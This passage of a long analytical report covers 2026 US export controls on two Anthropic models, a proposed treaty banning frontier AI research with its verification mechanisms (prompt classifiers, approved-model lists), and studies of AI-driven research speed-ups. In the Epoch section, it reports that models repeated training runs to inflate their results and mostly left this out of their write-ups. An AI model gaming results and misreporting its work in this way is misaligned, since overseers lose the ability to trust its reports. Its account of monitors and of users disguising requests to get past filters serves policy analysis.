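Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to American organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 as they were. Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, therefore stayed offline.

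On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which inconvenienced users after the model came back.

According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick's third letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power.

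### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS normally restricts an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS has often used these letters for chips, and sent them to Nvidia as recently as 2025 over sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern dealings with specific buyers, and that public restrictions often follow.

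The letter to Anthropic bound far fewer parties than the abandoned rule on model weights would have, but it restricted much more.

| | Rule of January 2025 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Any exporter of covered weights | Anthropic |
| What needed a licence | Moving the weights of closed models above a computing threshold | Any foreign person's access to two named models |
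| Text | Public | Private, until Bloomberg published it four days later |
| Time to comply | About four months | None |
| How it ended | BIS announced its withdrawal two days before the deadline | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, also allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the first ground in the models' reported hacking abilities. But Section 744.22 is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian lawyer or a Danish nurse, since it concerns military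 intelligence in named countries, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using it worldwide.

### Whether answering a question exports a model

The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export. That contradicted the position BIS had held on remote access since 2009. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over such access, was still before Congress.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is difficult to treat access to the model as a deemed export. To qualify, access would have to reveal the model's technology or source code. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights, architecture or code. Commerce might argue that access amounts to release because users can copy a model by distillation. But the regulations treat a similar case differently. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United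 States is not a deemed export, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another approach, controlling the model's answers instead of access to the model. A working exploit might count as controlled technology if it helped someone use controlled hacking tools. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and no particular kind of answer, so it did not take this approach.

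Rozenshtein's theory would matter more than the order itself for restricting help with AI research. BIS already controls technology for making some advanced chips, so it could argue that an unpublished chip design written by a model needs a licence. BIS would find it harder to cover advice on keeping a training run stable, because the regulations do not list that kind of training software and much of the advice is in published papers.

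### Review and appeal

Kessler testified that Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review licence applications. He also said that this letter did not go through interagency review.

A company in Anthropic's position can apply for a licence, but the letter called for individual licences and Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. It can also appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, normally within 45 days. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it. Because Lutnick, the under secretary's superior, had signed the letter, Anthropic would have been asking the under secretary to overrule him.

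Courts offer limited help against such an order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge arbitrary agency action. A challenger can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the statute. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. No court ruled on whether access to a model is an export, so the government can argue again that it is, and another short order may end before a judge can decide.

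Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had followed the notice process required for emerging technologies, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard, which was an obvious question to ask because anyone could download Kimi K2.7.

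### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

Anthropic knows a user's approximate location from their internet connection, and often knows where their bank is, but neither shows citizenship. A filter based on location would misclassify both a German engineer in Boston and an American one in Berlin. Anthropic would need to check immigration papers as well as passports, because a foreigner with a green card counts as an American for this purpose.

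Business customers are harder still, because when a company connects Claude to its own software, Anthropic sees requests from the company's account and may know nothing about the person who typed them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned such companies that foreign staff could reach a restricted model indirectly, through a sales tool or a coding environment that passed requests to it. Automated agents can also pass requests to the model. The company would have to find each of these connections, work out who was using it, and keep records.

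If 100 million foreign users tried to use the model, even a check that wrongly admitted 0.1% of them would let 100,000 through. Civil penalties under export law do not require intent, and deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. A developer therefore has little reason to run an imperfect check when it could switch the model off.

The lack of notice made this worse. With a few months to prepare, Anthropic could have collected identity documents from individuals and asked businesses to vouch for their staff. Many users would have refused and lost access, but American customers with valid documents could have kept working. Nationality checks are vulnerable to fraud, though, and are most likely to stop foreigners who don't lie about their nationality. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused in February of copying Claude had used thousands of false accounts, and could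 probably borrow some American identities too.

The second letter avoided most of the problem by listing approved organisations and including their foreign employees. Checking whether a request comes from a listed company's account is much easier than checking the citizenship of the person who sent it. But a list works only for a modest number of customers, and somebody in government has to decide who belongs on it.

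### Foreign staff and allied users

For two weeks the order covered the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguard. Rozenshtein pointed out this risk on 15 June, and added that a lasting ban would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. The order ended too soon to test either prediction. The exemption of 26 June suggests that Commerce saw the problem.

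A longer order on these terms would hinder the American developer first, because its foreign staff would lose access to the model they were building. A laboratory in China would be affected little, since Anthropic already refused to sell it the product. The order could slow progress at the frontier if the developer were the leader, but it would hardly slow the countries named in the letter.

Allies lost access on the same terms as adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access. International partners in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work with Mythos, were still waiting to regain access on 30 June, after some American members had done so. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. That seems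 right, since nothing in Lutnick's stated reasons concerned Europe, but a European hospital or bank that depended on the model would still have lost it.

### What it did to AI research

Any effect on outside researchers was probably small. Anthropic's filter already limited Fable 5's help with frontier model development, and Opus 4.8, which the filter used as its fallback model, stayed online throughout. Rival developers had their own models. Researchers whose work did not trigger the filter lost more, but for less than three weeks, and a team can postpone difficult code that long without much harm.

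Anthropic's researchers had the most to lose. In its two statements about the order, the company did not say whether its American employees kept using the models internally. Ball speculated that people who want AI development to slow down, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the order. Nobody appears to have measured whether the order slowed AI development.

### What followed

No later order or published rule appears to have extended these controls to another developer, though the threat of one may have been enough to make developers cooperate. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it and work with officials to choose trusted early users. HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the scheme was after the order against Anthropic. On the day of the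 second letter, according to Mayer Brown, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and called this a short-term step.

Asked in July what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler also expected more rules on frontier releases. Mayer Brown suggests these could take the form of a temporary category on the control list, specifying publicly which technical abilities bring a model under control. Developers could then check a model before launch, and they would have something more definite to dispute than a private letter.

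## A proposed international ban on frontier AI research and how it would be checked

The June order bound one American company for 18 days while its competitors kept working. A treaty could in principle bind all of them. The most developed proposal for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. In November 2025 four of them published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt progress toward such systems, possibly for decades, until someone could build them safely. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

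The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a joint technical body would coordinate inspections. The agreement would restrict both computing power and research. On computing power, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned US rule on model weights, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. People could keep using existing models.

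### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- ways of splitting training among many sites, which could put it out of inspectors' reach, and methods designed to evade the computing thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
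- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Article VIII would let officials outlaw AI research, whereas Anthropic's filter on Fable 5, which covers some of the same subjects, only withholds one model's help. Officials would class each restricted activity as "controlled", which researchers could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments would have to stop prohibited research at home and could not assist it anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying controlled tools. The list does not mention answers from an AI model, but a government that let a company sell them for prohibited research would probably be breaking the rule against assistance.

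The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. It can be hard to tell in advance which research will do that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper on machine translation, which would have looked like an application. The draft leaves such cases to a research controls division, which could also update the definitions as the field develops.

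A version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader than the November draft. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. This would cover a university project on AI that reasons with hand-written logical rules. The November draft would restrict that project only if it materially advanced progress toward superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.

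### Why limits on chips would not be enough

The draft's authors say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and give three reasons for doing it here. The main one is that better algorithms would steadily undermine the limits on computing. They use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

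10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

operations after *t* years, and would reach 10²² in a little over four years. By the authors' calculation, 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. A model that now requires a banned training run would then be within reach of a small, unmonitored office. Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of yearly progress as high as sixtyfold, which would shorten the four years to about 14 months. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the draft's authors consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

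Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning. A different approach to AI might also succeed with far fewer chips than current methods need.

### How much computing the research itself needs

A separate ban on research would be unnecessary if researchers needed large clusters to make these discoveries, because the limits on chips would already stop them. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in its experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and estimated the capacity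 of the hardware.

About half of the innovations needed less capacity than eight H100s provide, and about half needed fewer operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The training runs in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on one machine with eight much older chips. Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in about 42 minutes at the speed assumed in the draft.

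Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. But some of these needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its developers tested it on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

These figures probably understate the computing power the research used. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also leave out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to limit their use, so a determined group might manage with fewer. Among innovations that needed significant computing power, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the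 median innovation of 2028 would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

Other research suggests that discovering a method is only part of the work. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* whether better algorithms help small and large developers equally. Suppose an old method needs *C* operations to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs *C* / *f*(*C*). If *f* is 10 at every scale, all developers save the same proportion of operations, but if *f* grows with *C*, large developers save a greater proportion.

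Most of the improvements tested did not depend on scale, and together gave less than a tenfold saving. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. Compared with the LSTM, an earlier design for processing text, it was 7.9 times as efficient at one performance target and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer, together with a better way of dividing computing between larger models and more data, accounted for 88% of the estimated progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

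Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 350 depends on a long extrapolation. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up at the time. Researchers limited to 16 chips would look for algorithms that work well at that scale.

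The two studies are compatible, as the transformer shows. Inventing it took very little computing, but most of the benefit went to developers who later used it in large training runs. A secret group with a few chips could find a valuable method without being able to exploit it or even recognise its value. Limits on large training runs would hold such a group back more than Barnett's figures alone suggest, but they would not stop it passing the method to someone with a larger cluster.

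### How inspectors would look for violations

Scher, one of the draft's four authors, published a study in June 2026 of how governments could check that research had stopped. It considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with its own hidden data centre. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might continue banned work, although such companies are generally law-abiding. Academics or small groups might carry on out of conviction, but would probably progress slowly unless they found a new approach. The study lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

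| Group | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of plans and papers before publication | Misses groups that nobody has identified |
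| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what models are asked to do, approved models only | Misses hidden chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of models able to do AI research, securing algorithms and data | Does not show that research has stopped |

Many of the mechanisms have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none ever has. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding covert projects, and that automated review would be the best way to monitor known companies.

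Detection is hard mainly because the research needs so little equipment. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. According to the draft, intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could find those with 1,000, and they would probably have difficulty below 100. Unlike a nuclear weapons programme, which needs reactors or enrichment plants, AI research has no other conspicuous input.

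Researchers are easier to find than small computing clusters. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and inspectors could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared into a secret programme. Tracking researchers becomes less useful as models take over their work, because anyone can copy a model, and a project that uses models in place of people has fewer staff who might report it. A covert project now needs both human experts and computing power, but Scher expects it to need only computing power once models are good enough.

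One check relies on the need for scale that Gundlach and colleagues describe. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods nobody had published before the ban. A group that made a discovery on hidden chips would risk exposure if it tried to use it on a large monitored cluster. A state with a large hidden cluster could avoid the check.

### Restricting what models can do

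Three of the mechanisms would act on AI models, much as an assistance restriction does.

**Monitoring what models are asked to do.** Classifiers would read every prompt, tool call and answer on monitored chips and flag restricted research. AI companies already run classifiers for other dangerous subjects, so Scher thinks adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers covered everything would be much harder. An American company would have to show China that no server was answering unfiltered questions, without revealing its customers' conversations or its own software.

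Users could also disguise their requests, as they can with Anthropic's filter. And because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, inspectors would have to cover almost every relevant cluster to be confident. According to the draft, inspectors could also connect chips with slow cables, which with 2025 methods would allow the chips to run models but not to train large ones. But a model running on those chips could still write training code, because the hardware would handle that like any other use of the model.

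The draft treated this problem as one that could wait, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so an agreement adopted today would probably need to monitor the use of models from the start.

**Allowing chips to run only approved models.** Inspectors could control which models a chip will run instead of reading conversations. They could ban specific models, allow any below a certain size, or allow only those on an approved list. Scher favours an approved list because nobody can reliably prove that a model is incapable of AI research, and a list of banned models would miss any that inspectors had not yet recognised as dangerous.

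To get a model onto the list, a developer might remove relevant material from its training data, train it to refuse, or try to make it "unlearn" the skill. Scher says all of these face significant robustness challenges. A year earlier, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) had rated a related measure as technically ready. The measure was to add a rule against accelerating AI research to a model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Such a rule is easy to write, but making a model obey it when users try to get around it is still an unsolved problem.

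The chips would also have to prove which model they were running without revealing its weights. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. However, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that checking data centres in general could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The checks would use special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that all sides trust to process confidential information.

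To prevent models that can do AI research from existing or spreading, Scher suggests that an agreement could limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would also have to retrain the model a little to check for hidden abilities, and even then they could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. Such a rule would also make new models worse at ordinary programming, one of their most valuable uses.

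Governments could restrict the release of weights for models that already have these abilities and require better security at AI companies. Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. The rules would also come too late for models whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but could still keep stronger ones from spreading.

### How far research might fall

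Scher expects a ban to cut the effort going into frontier AI research to roughly 1–10% of its former level, but calls this estimate informal and speculative. Scher reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that prison sentences and social stigma would deter many others, and that investors would withdraw. The estimate is not based on a survey or the history of an earlier ban.

The estimate seems plausible for large companies, which can't easily hide thousands of staff or raise billions of dollars for an illegal project. It is less plausible for small groups, because deterrence depends partly on the chance of being caught, and they are the hardest to catch.

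A 90–99% fall in research effort might not reduce progress by the same proportion. If the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies represent current effort, between 50 and 500 people would remain. The draft quotes the head of an Amazon AI laboratory as saying there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. The effect on progress would depend heavily on whether those people stopped. The estimate also seems to be about how people would respond to the threat of prison. That threat would not affect AI models, so a few violators with enough chips could replace some of the lost labour with automated AI research.

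### Objections and the authors' replies

Some critics reject the whole proposal because they do not believe superintelligence threatens human survival. The objections below also matter to people who believe it does.

**Freedom of research.** In the United States, a ban would face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified AI research and forbade its publication, courts would treat this as a "classic prior restraint" and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. This would be difficult to show for a paper on training efficiency, because the danger would depend on what other people did with it years later.

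The draft replies that a ban is necessary to avoid superintelligence, whatever the harm to science, and that the proposed ban is narrow. It cites the US law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone produces it. But it concedes that whether this law is constitutional when private citizens create the information is unresolved, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher adds that monitoring AI models raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Even so, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model's help.

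The surveillance measures Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors, and secure offices where staff cannot bring their own phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and suggests using automated systems that report only suspected violations to human inspectors.

The draft argues that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the book's website, compares the ban to nuclear arms treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those treaties mainly involved counting missiles and inspecting military or industrial sites, while checking a research ban would mean reading scientists' code and questioning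 them about their ideas.

**Unequal enforcement.** Only the United States and China would initially sit on the agreement's governing council. They would supply the resident auditors, conduct the interviews and receive all the information that the technical body collected. Each challenge inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, which smaller countries could not do. The paper defends this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who has the power to make an agreement work. It also proposes less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, and admits that other members might see this as unfair.

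A ban could also fall hardest on people who obey it. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports that critics think it would drive research underground or into less trustworthy states. To counter this, the draft would deny advanced chips to countries outside the agreement and offer members continued access. This would work better against a country planning a huge training run than against one with a few good researchers and a small cluster.

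**Covert state projects.** Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that the problem exists even if nobody is cheating. A state may keep inspectors out of a classified research programme or military data centre for unrelated reasons, and its rivals then cannot tell whether it is hiding banned work.

Barnett replies that the Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, and that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. But inspections do not guarantee that an agreement will last. Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had on-site inspections and still collapsed in 2019 after years of mutual accusations. Research projects are also much harder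 to count than missiles.

If inspections and sanctions failed, the draft would allow members to use force. MIRI's *Summary* describes a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The threat might deter a small state from starting a secret project. It would be much less credible against a nuclear power, and an attack based on mistaken reports of such a project could start a war.

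## How much a restriction could slow others, and for how long

Scher's estimate of how far a treaty would cut research effort was informal, and nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for restricting a model's help. But researchers have begun to measure how much models speed up AI research, so a rough calculation is possible. With today's substitutes, a filter like Anthropic's would probably delay a year-long project by days or weeks. The delay would reach several months only if the laboratory had no good alternative to the restricted model.

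### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the speed-up inside a leading developer. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

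This conclusion is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

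Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80% guess is right, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

One good research idea could instead have raised the pace without much help from AI. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR had seen internal evidence that Epoch had not, but METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are not public.

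### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

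Anthropic was therefore restricting know-how about its research for much the same reason that it restricts its models' help. The concern is plausible, because a rival that learned which kind of training had produced most of Anthropic's recent gains could skip many of the experiments Anthropic ran to find out.

The redactions also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a restriction on help is justified, since they must trust METR's account of much of the speed-up. Anthropic's public account had already proved incomplete. In August the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the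 private version's indicators.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at roughly a doubling of the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

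Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. That check could have helped show whether a developer that gains time uses it for safeguards.

### Experiments on choosing and inventing methods

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design experiments. They gave each model eight open-ended problems, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning an existing model. On each problem, the work went as follows:

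1. The model under test describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100 chip.
3. The coding agent reports the results.
4. The model decides what to try next, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

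Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the best expert. The highest multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration, so recent models have mostly become quicker at reaching a good result.

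Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

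GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that violated the spirit of the task. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better, and mostly left this out of their write-ups. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

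Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it didn't mention the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the published result, so these models also had trouble implementing a method they probably already knew.

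### Why the measurements differ

METR studied a company where people set the direction and correct the models' mistakes. TasteVal supplied the problem and a quick, reliable score, and left the model to choose experiments. Epoch's models had to do everything, including deciding whether their own idea had worked. Models can therefore speed up a laboratory a great deal and still do badly when they work alone. Judgement about what is worth studying is harder to test, because experts often disagree about it. For a test built on 92 pairs of safety research proposals, Anthropic estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's labels only 77% of the time.

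The human comparisons also differed. TasteVal's experts made a fresh attempt with a limited budget, and some of those attempts presumably went badly. Epoch used SDPO, a published success, and researchers rarely publish the many ideas that fail. Most human researchers given the same budget might not have matched SDPO either.

The largest differences come from what people mean by "speed-up". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have raised the productivity of the company's researchers far more. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, and compute growth has not sped up, so the doubling would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

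Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour *L* and experimental compute *C* matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*).

If *C* doesn't change, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase around tenfold, while stressing how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The ninefold figure assumes that the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour mattered more than compute, a smaller increase would be enough.

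Other measurements give lower figures. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculates that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people may use AI to make things that matter little to their project, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand.

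METR's timed experiments with software developers are the oldest and most cautious evidence. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) estimated that developers who returned for a second study took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Some developers skipped the study or left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the true gain may have been larger. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

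| Source | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic | About 2× | A developer's overall rate of progress |
| Cotra | About 10× | Researchers' labour, inferred from the overall rate |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 2.3× | Efficiency in choosing experiments on a set problem |
| METR, timed tasks | 18% less time | Open-source programming with late-2025 AI |
| Owen and Bye | 15% of the human gain | Inventing a training method without help |

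How long a project would take depends on the change in a laboratory's overall output, so a value near 2 is more suitable than 10. Even 2 may be too high for an outsider, because AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic would keep that advantage even if it removed every filter.

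### A worked estimate

Let *S* be the speed-up a laboratory gets from the best model, *A* the speed-up from the best available substitute, and *p* the share of its work that the restriction covers. Measure that share by how long the work would take without AI. One month of such work then takes (1 − *p*)/*S* months for the unrestricted part and *p*/*A* months for the rest, so

research speed = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*S* + *p*/*A*).

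Suppose, for illustration, that *S* = 2, *A* = 1.6 and *p* = 0.3. Work that would take one month unassisted then takes 0.35 + 0.1875 = 0.5375 months, which is a research speed of 1.86. A project that takes 12 months with the best model would take 24 months unassisted, so under the restriction it takes 24 × 0.5375 = 12.9 months, about 27 days longer.

If the laboratory has no useful substitute, *A* = 1 and its research speed falls to 1.54. The same project then takes 15.6 months, a delay of 3.6 months.

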